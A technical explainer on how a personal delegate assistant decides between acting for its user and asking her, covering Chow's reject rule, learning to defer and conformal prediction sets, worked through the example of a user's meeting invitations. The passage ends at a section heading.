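# When an assistant acting for one person should act and when it should ask: selective prediction, learning to defer and conformal prediction

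## The delegate's decision and the vocabulary for it

A delegate is software that predicts what one person, its user, would choose, and then either acts on that prediction in the user's name or asks the user. It might answer meeting invitations, reorder groceries or adjust the heating. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) uses the term "delegation assistants" for such systems, which take in a user's preferences so they can plan and act without new instructions each time.

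Offices already use simpler tools than a delegate. Between late April and early May 2026, Microsoft gave a first group of customers a Copilot feature that accepts and declines meetings automatically. Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* lists rules a user can type in, such as accepting anything from their manager when the calendar is free. Copilot applies these rules without having to predict what the user would decide. A delegate has to make that prediction in cases the user's rules don't cover, and it can be wrong.

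Wrong actions can harm the user, but questions take up the user's attention. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a benchmark for agents that must act or ask, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a fair reading of the request. Deleting it permanently is riskier, although the request is the same. Yet an agent that asks about every file defeats its own purpose. The burden of a question also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who supervises several agents at once, so each question from one agent uses up attention that the others may need.

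*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives an assistant four options: stay silent, ask, assist (offer a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject) and act. It assigns separate penalties to interruptions, questions, wrong execution and loss of privacy. In the calculation of whether to act or ask, a draft that waits for approval counts as a question, because it takes the user's attention and changes nothing until they respond.

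Pochampally separates an agent's requests for a missing fact (which of two files with the same name do you mean?) from its requests for permission (may I delete this for good?). An agent can know every fact and still lack permission. The three methods below determine only when a prediction is good enough to use, and they assume that the predictor has permission to use it.

### Ana's invitations

Suppose a delegate answers meeting invitations for a user called Ana. It has her standing permission to accept or decline, and a record of 40 of her past answers. Asking her a question counts as a loss of 1 unit, defined as the burden of a short interruption. A wrong reply counts as a loss of 20, because she then sits through a meeting she did not want or misses one she did. Ana also requires that at most 5% of the replies the delegate sends be wrong, where "wrong" means that she would have chosen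 otherwise.

Suppose that 100 invitations arrive and the delegate's best guess would be right for 85 of them. Ana loses 1 unit for each question and 20 for each wrong reply. If the delegate asks about every invitation, she loses 100 units. If it replies to all of them, 15 replies are wrong and she loses 300. Now suppose it replies to the 60 invitations on which it is most confident and asks about the other 40. If only 2 of the 60 replies are wrong, she loses 40 units from the questions and 40 from the errors, 80 in total. But if the delegate's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, about 9 of the 60 replies will be wrong and she will lose about 220 units, more than twice as much as if it asked every time. So the gain depends on the rejector, the rule that determines in each case whether the delegate acts or asks.

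### Three bodies of work on holding back

Selective prediction, often called prediction with a reject option, means predicting on some cases and abstaining on the rest. C. K. Chow introduced the idea in papers published in 1957 and 1970. The second, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, describes the optimal rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system, which is essentially to abstain when the most likely answer is not likely enough. It also relates the error rate to the rejection rate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys later work. It describes each system as a predictor, which proposes an answer, and a rejector, which accepts or rejects it. The two may be separate programs or parts of a single model.

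Learning to defer addresses a gap in selective prediction, which ignores who gets the rejected case. Usually a human has to decide it, and this human makes mistakes too, often on particular kinds of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method under that name. It trains the rejector on the results of the whole system, human included, so that the rejector hands over a case when the human is predicted to do better. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention with a fixed penalty as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant penalty.

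Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a list of options built to contain the user's true choice with a stated probability. For one of Ana's invitations, the set may hold "accept", "decline", both or neither. A set with exactly one option, called a singleton, is the usual signal to act. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, traces the method to conversations with Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik in the summer of 1996. Gammerman's inaugural lecture at Royal Holloway, University of London, that December was perhaps its first public announcement. The standard book is *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2022). The method is attractive because the stated probability holds for a finite amount of data and for any predictor, good or bad, as long as one assumption about the data is true.

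That assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the past and new cases does not change their joint probability. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, note that it is slightly weaker than the usual assumption that cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For Ana, it means that if someone shuffled her 40 old invitations and the newest one together, along with the answers, nobody could tell from the pile which came last. If she changed jobs after the thirtieth, someone might well be able to tell.

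The usual versions of selective and conformal prediction also need calibration data, which are past cases with known answers that the developer keeps out of training and uses to set the threshold for acting. A threshold chosen on the training cases would let the delegate act too often, because the predictor has already seen those answers. If the delegate trains on 20 of Ana's 40 answers, only 20 remain for deciding how confident it must be to act.

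### What the rates measure

A delegate's acting rate is the share of cases on which it acts. Its error rate when acting, known in the literature as selective risk, is the share of those cases in which the user would have chosen differently. In the example, the delegate replied to 60 of 100 invitations and got 2 wrong, so its acting rate is 60% and its error rate when acting is 3.3%, which is within Ana's limit.

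An acting rate or an error rate means little without the other. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical language models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. As a share of all questions, the first model gets fewer wrong (0.05% against 8%), but the second gets more right (72% against 4.95%). Neither comparison shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The paper therefore compares error rates at the same acting rate.

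Papers on selective prediction call the acting rate "coverage", but papers on conformal prediction use the same word for the probability that a prediction set contains the true choice. The unambiguous name for that probability is "set coverage". A delegate that always outputs the set "accept or decline" has a set coverage of 100% and an acting rate of 0%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses "coverage" in both senses, and *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses it for the share of cases accepted, although it builds prediction sets. A claim of "90% coverage" for a calendar assistant could thus mean that it answers nine invitations in ten, or that its list of options contains the right reply nine times in ten.

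Set coverage is guaranteed on average over all cases, not for each one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can fall far below the stated level on cases selected for special interest. A delegate that acts only on singleton sets selects cases in this way, so set coverage does not give its error rate when acting.

Authors also divide by different totals when they calculate "risk". *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) studies personal agents that reuse a stored response when a classifier is confident about what the user wants. It defines risk as the share of all requests on which the agent acts and is wrong. By that measure, the delegate with 2 wrong replies has a risk of 2%, because the total includes the 40 invitations it asked about. The less often an agent acts, the more this measure understates the share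 of its actions that are wrong. On a small set of assistant requests, Basu's best method lets the agent act on 18.5% of them while keeping risk to at most 10%. That guarantee would still hold if 54% of the agent's actions were wrong, since 10 is 54% of 18.5. The actual error rate may be much lower, but the method doesn't guarantee that to a user like Ana, who cares about the replies sent in her name.

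### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A rejector can abstain because a case is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. Hendrickx and colleagues call these ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection.

An invitation is ambiguous when the delegate cannot recover Ana's choice from the information it has. For example, she may accept the Thursday project call about half the time, depending on how far behind she is with other work, which the calendar does not show. An invitation can also be ambiguous because the predictor is too simple to capture a real pattern in her choices. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more examples of the same kind would solve neither problem. An invitation is unfamiliar when it is unlike the 40 past ones, such as a first request to sit on a hiring panel. More examples would help in this case. Unfamiliar cases can also come from a deliberate attempt to mislead the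 model, or from a gradual change in the kinds of invitations that arrive.

Software that detects ambiguity can miss novelty. Many common predictors, such as logistic regression and standard neural networks, learn only how the answer depends on the input. They report low confidence when a case falls between two answers, but they don't model which inputs are common, so they can report high confidence about a hiring panel unlike any in their training data. Methods that measure how close a case is to past ones can detect novelty but miss ambiguity. A model of the full joint distribution can detect both, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that with many input features it needs either a very large training set or strong assumptions. A delegate with only 40 answers to learn from will have to rely on strong assumptions. When there are only two possible answers, conformal prediction roughly separates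 ambiguity from novelty. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a prediction set containing both answers as ambiguity, and an empty set, where neither answer fits the past cases, as novelty.

The difference affects how useful a question is. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, consider a home assistant that gives two actions the same predicted likelihood, one based on a long record of the user's own behaviour and the other on patterns among other people. They argue that when the user's own choices vary, repeated questions may never produce a stable prediction, and the assistant may do better to pick a reversible action and ask only when the stakes are high. When the likelihood is based on other people's habits, the assistant learns something by asking. The argument is sound with respect to learning, but Ana's answer about the Thursday call still settles what to do this Thursday,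 and at 1 unit against 20 that can be reason enough to ask.

### How a delegate differs from a medical classifier

Much of the literature is about something like a medical classifier. In the example Madras and colleagues use, a model looks for melanoma and passes difficult cases to a doctor, who can run further tests. If the doctor is even worse than the model at spotting non-pigmented melanoma, the model should decide those cases itself, even when its confidence is low. The patient, the doctor and the truth about the tissue are separate in this example, but when a delegate acts for Ana, she is the person affected, the person it can ask, and the person whose wishes determine the right answer.

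The delegate therefore has few labels. A hospital can pool data from thousands of patients, and Madras and colleagues suggest sampling decisions from many doctors, because people's judgements follow common trends. Other users' answers may likewise help a delegate guess what Ana will do. They are much weaker support for a promise to her about its error rate, because a rate of 5% across a thousand users is compatible with 30% for Ana. Her own 40 answers are few by the field's standards, since Basu treats 134 calibration examples as a small set.

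A shift is a change after calibration in the cases the user faces or in what the user would choose. Vovk recalls Leibniz's objection to Jacob Bernoulli that causes do not stay constant, so probabilities do not either. A shift can be invisible from outside. If Ana stops taking calls after four because her child has started school, late invitations still look the same, and her past answers to them were consistent. A new one therefore seems neither ambiguous nor unfamiliar, and the delegate confidently accepts it. The delegate gets partial feedback, meaning it sees her true choice only when it asks, so it may not find out about the mistake unless she complains.

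Finally, the delegate asks the same person whose decision it is trying to predict. Ana's considered answer about her own meeting is right by definition, whereas a doctor asked about a tumour can be wrong. This removes much, but not all, of the problem that learning to defer was designed to handle. If Ana taps "accept" between two calls and then cancels on the morning of the meeting, the delegate has stored an answer that she would dispute.

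## The cost rule, and learning to defer when the expert is the user

Under the rejection rule that Chow described in 1970, the delegate acts when the expected loss from acting is less than the loss from asking. Let p be the probability that the delegate's best guess is what Ana would choose. A wrong reply is a loss of 20 units to her, and a question is a loss of 1. The delegate's guess is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from acting is 20 × (1 − p). The delegate should therefore act when 20 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means when p is above 95%. At exactly 95%, the two losses are equal.

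Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule in general form. The system should act only if the probability of its most likely answer exceeds 1 − c, where c is the cost of asking divided by the cost of a wrong act. For Ana, c is 1/20. They consider only values of c below one half. With two options, the likelier of "accept" and "decline" is right at least half the time, so if a question cost Ana 10 units or more, making c at least one half, the delegate would never have reason to ask.

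A delegate that follows the rule also stays within Ana's limit of 5% wrong replies on average, as long as its probabilities are accurate, because it sends only replies with at least a 95% chance of being right. But a delegate can stay within the limit without following the rule. Suppose it sends 50 replies that are each 99% likely to be right and another 10 that are each 80% likely. It can expect 2.5 wrong replies out of 60, or 4.2%, which is within the limit. Yet the ten doubtful replies cost Ana 40 units on average, and asking her about them would have cost 10. The limit allows this because it applies to the average, so clear cases can offset doubtful ones, while the cost rule applies to each case separately.

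### Unequal costs and unreliable confidence

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule for a cost of rejection that varies from case to case, so the threshold changes with the cost. If Ana is giving a talk and an interruption costs her 6 units, the delegate should act when its confidence is above 70%. The threshold also depends on the cost of a wrong act. If a question costs 1 unit, the threshold is 50% for moving a file to the Trash, where a mistake costs the owner 2 units to reverse, and 99.8% for a permanent deletion, where a mistake costs 500.

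The two kinds of error can also differ in cost. Suppose a wrong acceptance costs Ana 10 units, because she can leave the meeting early, and a wrong refusal costs her 40. The delegate works out the expected cost of each reply and compares the lower one with the cost of a question. If a question costs 1 unit, the delegate should accept when the probability that she would accept is above 90%, but decline only when the probability that she would decline is above 97.5%. The reply with the lower expected cost is not always the one she would probably give. Suppose a question costs 6 units during the talk, and there is a 45% chance that she would accept an invitation. Accepting has an expected cost of 5.5 units and declining has one of 18, so the delegate should accept, even though she would probably decline. This minimises expected cost, but it is an odd way to act on someone's behalf, and a designer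 who wants to rule it out has to add a constraint.

All of this assumes that when the delegate reports 95%, it is right 95% of the time. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that probability estimates can be unreliable when the model is wrong for the data or highly flexible. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) derives the extra expected cost of a decision on the wrong side of the threshold, which is the distance between the true probability and the threshold. In Ana's units, that is 20 times the distance between p and 95%. If the delegate reports 97% on an invitation where it is right 85% of the time, it acts at an expected cost of 3 when a question would have cost 1. If it reports 90% where it is right 99% of the time, it asks needlessly, which costs her 0.8 more than acting would have on average. A needless question never wastes more than 1 unit, but an overconfident reply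 can cost up to 19 units more than asking. A delegate with doubtful probabilities should therefore require more than 95% before acting.

Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold p falls, so Ana's delegate should do the same thing whether p is 96% or 99%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues build on this by training classifiers that weigh the two kinds of error unequally, so that each learns directly whether a probability exceeds a given value. For Ana, one classifier would learn whether her chance of accepting is above 95%, and another whether it is above 5%. The delegate accepts if the first classifier puts the chance above 95%, declines if the second puts it at 5% or below, and otherwise asks. The drawback is that the penalties for errors and interruptions are fixed during training. If the penalty for an interruption changes during the day, the delegate needs either the probability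 itself or a new pair of classifiers.

### The learning-to-defer loss

Chow's rule gives every rejected case a known price. In learning to defer, the price depends on what the human then does with the case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system like this:

- if the system acts, the loss is the cost of the model's error;
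- if it defers, the loss is the cost of the human's error, plus any fee for asking.

Each training example consists of a case, the true answer and the human's answer. When errors are equally bad whoever makes them and there is no fee for deferring, the best rule is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess.

Mozannar and Sontag argue that training a model, estimating the human's accuracy separately and comparing the two can fail when the model is simple. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, the human is perfect on the larger group, and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. A model trained on all the cases has to use one line for both groups and fits neither. If the model and the rejector are trained together, the model can leave the larger group to the human and fit the other. In 200 simulated trials of this kind,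 joint training was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than the separate method.

That result came from a variant of their loss that drops every case the human gets right from the model's own training. With the standard weighting, the one they prove consistent, joint training only matched the separate method. The better-performing variant would be useless for a delegate, because if Ana is always right, it drops all 40 of her answers and the delegate learns only to ask.

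Training cannot minimise the system's loss directly, because the loss counts mistakes. A small change in the model's scores usually leaves the count as it was, and then suddenly flips a decision, so the training algorithm gets no indication of which way to move. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smoother function that should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "ask" as one more option. Ana's delegate would have three scores, for "accept", "decline" and "ask", and convert them into shares that add up to 1. For each past case, the surrogate is

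−log(share of the true answer) − log(share of "ask"),

with the second term present only if the human got that case right.

A surrogate is consistent if the function that minimises it, out of all possible functions, makes the same decisions as the best rule for the original loss. This surrogate is consistent because, for any one case, it is smallest when each reply's share is proportional to its probability of being right and the share of "ask" is proportional to the human's probability of being right. "Ask" therefore gets the largest share exactly when the human is at least as likely to be right as the best reply.

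Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that a system can make good decisions with this surrogate and still produce poor probability estimates. They simulated a human who labels small photographs with 75% accuracy on five classes and guesses at random on the other five. The formula that converts the share of "ask" into the human's probability of being right gave a value above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Their loss trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each option, and another for whether the human will be right. They prove that this loss is also consistent, and it cut the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy from 7.58% (with the impossible values rounded down to 1) to 3.01%. They caution that one-vs-all classifiers may perform poorly when data are scarce or some classes are rare. Forty answers is little data, and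 refusals will also be rare if Ana accepts most invitations.

### When the expert is the user

When Ana is the expert, the true answer is what she would choose, and the expert's answer is what she replies when the delegate asks. If her reply is correct by definition, the two always agree, so the loss from expert error is zero and only the fee for asking remains. The delegate then compares the expected loss from acting, 20 × (1 − p), with the fee of 1, so learning to defer reduces to Chow's rule.

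This is the special case of a constant penalty that Mao describes. In most applications a constant penalty is a simplification, because experts such as doctors and moderators make mistakes. For an assistant acting for one person, the penalty is constant because the expert it asks is the user.

The surrogate gives the same rule, but only if it includes the fee. Verma and Nalisnick consider a human who is always right and a model that cannot tell two options apart. Each option gets a share of 1/4 and deferring gets 1/2, so the system rightly defers. But if the model becomes 99% sure of "accept", the shares are 0.495 for "accept", 0.005 for the other option and 0.5 for deferring, so the system still defers. Without a fee, a delegate trained on Ana's answers would ask about every invitation. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, include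 a fee by giving the "ask" term a weight of 1 minus the cost of deferring. For Ana the weight is 0.95, so "ask" wins only if neither reply has a probability above 95%.

The reduction identifies the best rule but not how to train a delegate that comes close to it, and joint training may still help. Mao reports an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) that a threshold on a predictor's confidence is generally suboptimal unless the predictor is the best possible one. If Ana's predictor is too simple to capture all her habits, it may be better for it to fit the rest of her calendar well and project calls poorly, since the delegate would ask about those calls anyway. The delegate no longer needs a model of the human's skill, which helps when it has 40 answers to learn from.

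### Careless, late and missing answers

Besides tapping the wrong reply in haste, Ana may give different answers to the same question on different days. She may also reply too late or, as users of deployed agents sometimes do, not at all. Let e be the share of her answers that she would disown on reflection, and n the share of questions that she does not answer in time. Suppose that when she stays silent, the delegate sends its best guess at the deadline. A question then costs 1 unit for the interruption, plus (1 − n) × 20e for careless answers, plus n × 20(1 − p) for the guesses. Acting at once costs 20(1 − p). Acting is cheaper when

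p > 1 − e − 0.05 / (1 − n).

The outcome also depends on what happens when she doesn't answer the assistant. If the invitation then goes unanswered, and that is as bad for her as a wrong reply, her silence adds 20n to the cost of asking, and the threshold falls much further.

| Careless answers (e) | Unanswered questions (n) | Act above, if silence leads to a best guess | Act above, if silence is as bad as a wrong reply |
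|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 4% | 0% | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| 0% | 25% | 93.3% | 70% |
| 4% | 25% | 89.3% | 67% |
| 10% | 25% | 83.3% | 62.5% |

With these lower thresholds, the cost rule no longer guarantees Ana's other condition, the 5% limit. At 67%, a reply may have nearly one chance in three of being wrong. The rule may favor acting over asking someone who will not answer, but that doesn't make the reply any more likely to be right. If the limit is firm, the delegate has to keep asking even when the rule favors acting, or its designer has to find a better response to silence, such as a tentative acceptance that Ana can withdraw.

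Another remedy for carelessness is to ask again. Suppose the delegate asks twice, plus a third time if the answers differ, and Ana's slips are independent. At a slip rate of 10%, the expected cost is about 2.7 units, compared with 3 for a single question. At 4%, it is about 2.2, compared with 1.8. So repeating the question helps only if the user slips often, and it helps less if she tends to make the same slip each time.

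If Ana's slip rate is constant, Chow's rule still applies, and a rate of 4% only raises the expected loss of asking from 1 unit to 1.8. The full theory of learning to defer matters when her slip rate varies with the case. Suppose one invitation in six has a long agenda that she skims. She slips on 20% of these and on 2% of the rest, which averages 5%. The delegate guesses right on 85% of the long ones. Going by her average, the expected loss on a long one is 2 units for asking and 3 for acting, so the delegate asks. But her 20% slip rate on these invitations makes the expected loss of asking 5 units, so the delegate should act.

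To learn this, a system needs separate records of Ana's considered choice and her quick answer. A hospital can compare a doctor's diagnosis with a biopsy, but Ana's record contains only what she tapped. The delegate can find slips only through later cancellations or repeated questions.

The slips also distort the predictor's measured accuracy. If she slips at random on 10% of invitations, even a perfect model of her considered choices will match her taps only 90% of the time. A delegate that tests itself against those taps and requires 95% agreement will never act. The correct threshold here is 85% for her considered choice, which corresponds to 78% agreement with her taps.

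### What the proofs are worth with 40 answers

Consistency describes what happens with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Mao and colleagues prove a more practical guarantee, called an H-consistency bound, where H is the family of models in use. It limits how far a system's true loss can be above the best in the family, given how far its surrogate loss is above the minimum.

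The paper's bound for the logistic surrogate is discouraging for Ana, if a wrong reply counts as a loss of 1 and a question as 0.05. In the favourable case where her delegate's family of models contains one as good as any, the theorem limits the excess loss to about √(3.9ε), where ε is how far the surrogate loss is above its minimum. If training brings ε down to 0.01, the bound is about 0.2 per invitation, as much as the loss from four questions. A delegate that asks about everything needs no training, and it loses at most 0.05 more per invitation than the best rule.

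Mao and colleagues also derive a bound for a finite sample. With 40 answers and 95% confidence, the sampling-error term alone brings the bound to about 1.8, although a delegate that always acts and is always wrong has a loss of only 1. Ana would have to answer tens of millions of questions to bring that term down to the loss from asking one question. Worst-case bounds are usually very pessimistic, and a delegate may well do better with 40 answers, but only testing it can show that.

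Modelling the user's slips requires even more data. Mozannar and Sontag's sample bound includes a term that depends on how many mistakes the human makes in the data. If Ana slips on 10% of her 40 answers, that term is as large as if the rejector had learned from two examples. When the human never errs, the bound reduces to an earlier one for learning with rejection, and they take this as a sign that deferring to an expert requires more data than rejection does. With a few dozen answers, it is safer to estimate one overall slip rate than to learn which invitations Ana answers carelessly.

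A surrogate loss is "realizable H-consistent" if minimising it finds a zero-loss solution whenever the model family contains one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, note that neither Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate nor Verma and Nalisnick's has this property. They construct losses that have it, are also consistent in the ordinary sense, and come with H-consistency bounds. This is a real theoretical advance, but the zero-loss property is of little use for a delegate. When every question adds to the loss, only a delegate that never asks and is never wrong can achieve zero loss, and such a delegate would not need a rejector.

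Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, study routers that choose between models of different cost. They observe that a router can need more labelled data than the classifiers it chooses between, so they use unlabelled cases to correct it after training. With high probability, the correction finds the best choice for a case when its margin of error is narrower than the gap between the best and second-best choices. A similar method might suit Ana, whose calendar holds many invitations that the delegate never asked about. It would be least reliable near the 95% threshold, but acting and asking are almost equally good there, so a wrong decision would do her little harm.

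### Adapting to a new person from a few answers

If one person has given too few answers to learn from, a system might learn from many people and then adapt to that person. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) does this for experts who were absent from the training data. Each expert supplies a context set, a small collection of cases with the correct answers and the expert's answers. A neural network condenses this set into a description of the expert, which the rejector uses along with the new case. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, so it can recognise an expert who is weak overall but good with, say, pictures of cars.

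The tests used photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with context sets of 50, 50 and 140 examples. Each simulated expert was always right on one class (five for traffic signs) and had a set chance of being right on the others. Training used ten experts, and the test replaced five of them with new ones. The adaptive system beat one that modelled only the average expert, but its advantage shrank as the experts' skills became more alike.

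When an expert has no context set, the version with the condensed description acts on nearly 99% of cases. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, because the system knows nothing about the person it would defer to. The same behavior would be a hazard in a delegate, which is least able to predict the choices of a new user with no history and should ask her about almost everything.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduce the number of answers needed from each expert during training to as few as 20. Their system uses these answers to learn when each expert tends to be right, generates artificial expert answers for the rest of the data, and trains the earlier method on the result. With 100 real answers per expert on a photograph test, two versions of the system reached 88.8% and 89.1% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for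 the classifier alone. Ramgolam and colleagues report that about 50 answers close most of the gap to a system trained on every expert's real answers.

The test conditions favored the method. The experts were again simulated, and each was perfect on eight of the ten classes. When the experts were perfect on only two, the same two versions did worse than the classifier alone, by 3.6 and 0.9 points. The method also needs each expert to be consistently right or consistently wrong on a given kind of case, because noise in the first few answers, which a careless user would produce, does disproportionate damage. At test time each expert still supplied 50 examples, more than Ana's whole record.

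These methods are hard to apply to a delegate mainly because they assume that true labels are plentiful. Ramgolam and colleagues have the true label of every training image and lack only the experts' opinions of the images, whereas Ana's opinion is itself the true label. A network could still condense her 40 answers into a description of her and use it to predict her next choice, with other users as the population. But the reported gains come from learning where a person is accurate, so they are not evidence that the methods can learn what a person wants. Tailor and colleagues justify using a population on the grounds that radiologists receive similar training and certification, but people's calendars have no such common standard. The methods fit a delegate most directly when the aim is to predict carelessness. Many users may make mistakes late in the day or on long agendas, and a few corrections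 from Ana could show how far she shares the pattern.

### A rejector that can be unsure

With so little data, the rejector itself may be wrong about whether to ask. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) apply conformal prediction to the rejector's decision, so that it can output a set of decisions instead of a single "defer" or "do not defer". If the set contains both, it is uncertain whether the model or the human should decide. They report that using this uncertainty led to safer decisions in tests that included image classification and hate speech. Their earlier workshop version, built on the one-vs-all loss, uses the uncertainty for abstention and consensus prediction, and reports improvements over the standard method on photographs.

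A hospital has a useful third option besides the model and the doctor, because it can call in a second doctor. Ana's delegate can ask only Ana. If it can't tell whether to ask her, it should normally ask, since a needless question does her far less harm than a wrong reply.

*No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a system that has no trained rejector. It builds a prediction set for each case and acts if the set contains only one option. Otherwise it passes the case to the expert with the best record of telling the remaining options apart. With 1,000 images for calibration, it reached 99.57% and 99.40% accuracy on two sets of images that many people had labelled, better than the model or the best expert alone. When the user is the only expert, the system doesn't need to choose between experts, so it acts when one option remains and asks the user in every other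 case. This rule doesn't account for the 20 units for a wrong reply or the 1 unit for a question unless the designer uses them to set the stated probability.

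## What a prediction set promises about the cases acted on

A delegate that acts when only one option remains in its prediction set needs a stated probability that its sets contain the right option. That probability applies to all its sets, but Ana cares about whether the replies it sends are right. Building a set for one of her invitations shows the difference.

### Building the set

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard recipe for split conformal prediction, the usual version of the method. Suppose again that the delegate trains on 20 of Ana's answers and calibrates on the other 20, and its designer wants a set coverage of 95%.

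1. For each calibration invitation, the delegate computes a score: 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the reply Ana chose. If the predictor gave "accept" 90% and she accepted, the score is 0.1. If she declined, it is 0.9.
2. The delegate sorts the n scores and takes the k-th smallest as its threshold, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − error level), rounded up. The error level here is 5%, and 21 × 0.95 is 19.95, so k is 20 and the threshold is the largest of the 20 scores. Suppose it is 0.70.
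3. For a new invitation, the delegate scores each possible reply in the same way and puts every reply with a score of at most 0.70 into the set. If "accept" has a probability of 80%, the scores are 0.20 for "accept" and 0.80 for "decline", so the set contains only "accept". If "accept" has 60%, the scores are 0.40 and 0.60, and the set contains both.

The theorem guarantees that this set contains Ana's true choice with a probability of at least 95% if the 20 calibration invitations and the new one are exchangeable. The proof uses only the ranks of 21 scores: the 20 calibration scores and the score of the reply Ana would give to the new invitation. Under exchangeability, and without ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the sorted list. The set misses her choice only if the new score is the largest, which has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. In general, with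 n calibration scores, the new score is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), and step 2 chooses k to make this at least 1 minus the error level. Ties can raise this probability but cannot lower it.

The guarantee still holds with a bad predictor, but the calibration scores are high, so the threshold rises and more sets contain both replies. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold computed from Ana's 20 answers may give coverage below 95%.

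### The error rate among singletons

The common rule is for a delegate to act when the prediction set contains only one option, and otherwise to show the user the options in the set and ask. Some robots that ask people for help also follow this rule.

With two possible replies and the score above, acting only when the set contains one reply is equivalent to using a confidence threshold. The scores of "accept" and "decline" add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.70 the set contains one reply exactly when the likelier reply has a probability above 70%. Chow's rule required 95% at Ana's prices. The conformal threshold can be so much lower because a set with both replies always contains the right one, so every invitation the delegate asks about counts as a success for set coverage. This allows for errors among the invitations it acts on.

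Suppose a delegate with a weak predictor gets a singleton on 25 of 100 invitations and both replies on the other 75. Coverage of 95% allows 5 misses, all of which must be among the 25 singletons. So 20% of the replies it sends can be wrong while its sets still meet the guarantee. By Ana's figures, the total loss is then 175 units, 75 from questions and 100 from errors, compared with 100 for asking every time. The better delegate that acted on 60 of her invitations could also send 5 wrong replies under the same guarantee. That is 8.3% of the replies it sends, which is over her limit.

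Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the general formula for two options. An empty set always misses and a set with both options never does. The error level is therefore the share of empty sets plus the share of singletons multiplied by the error rate among singletons. Rearranged, this gives

error rate among singletons = (error level − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

If 2 of the 100 sets are empty and 60 are singletons, the rate at an error level of 5% is 3/60, which is Ana's limit.

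The formula is exact for a version of the method that breaks ties at random and learns the true answer after every prediction. With a fixed calibration sample, the error level is only an upper limit on the share of misses, and the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate, again averaged over calibration samples. For a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ over those samples, the designer must build the sets at a stricter level, found by subtracting √(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the error level. With 20 calibration answers and a δ of 10%, the subtraction is 24 percentage points, far more than the 5 available. (The numerator should keep the original error level. The paper prints the stricter one there, but its derivation doesn't support that.)

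The delegate can evaluate the formula without knowing any new answers, because it only has to count how many of its sets are empty and how many are singletons. Ana's calendar holds plenty of invitations for that. The designer can repeat the count at several error levels and look for one that implies an acceptable error rate. There may be no such level that also gives a useful acting rate, because a lower error level makes the sets larger and leaves fewer singletons. In one of the paper's tests, which used a simple nearest-neighbour method on chemical data, no error level gave singletons on more than about 40% of cases.

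With more than two options, sets larger than a singleton can also miss. If Ana can also propose another time, the set "accept or decline" misses whenever she would have proposed one. Suppose 2 of the 5 misses are in such sets. Then only 3 of the 25 singletons are wrong, or 12%. The formula still gives 20% because it assigns every miss to the singletons, so 20% is now only an upper bound. Counting the sets can't show how far below 20% the true rate is.

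The problem also occurs in practice. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data by Jin and Candès, in which the prediction sets had an error level of 1%. Of the sets that contained only "active", the result chemists hope for, more than 30% were wrong. A guarantee that holds on average over all cases allows this if no more than about one set in thirty contains only "active".

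### Scores that produce more singletons

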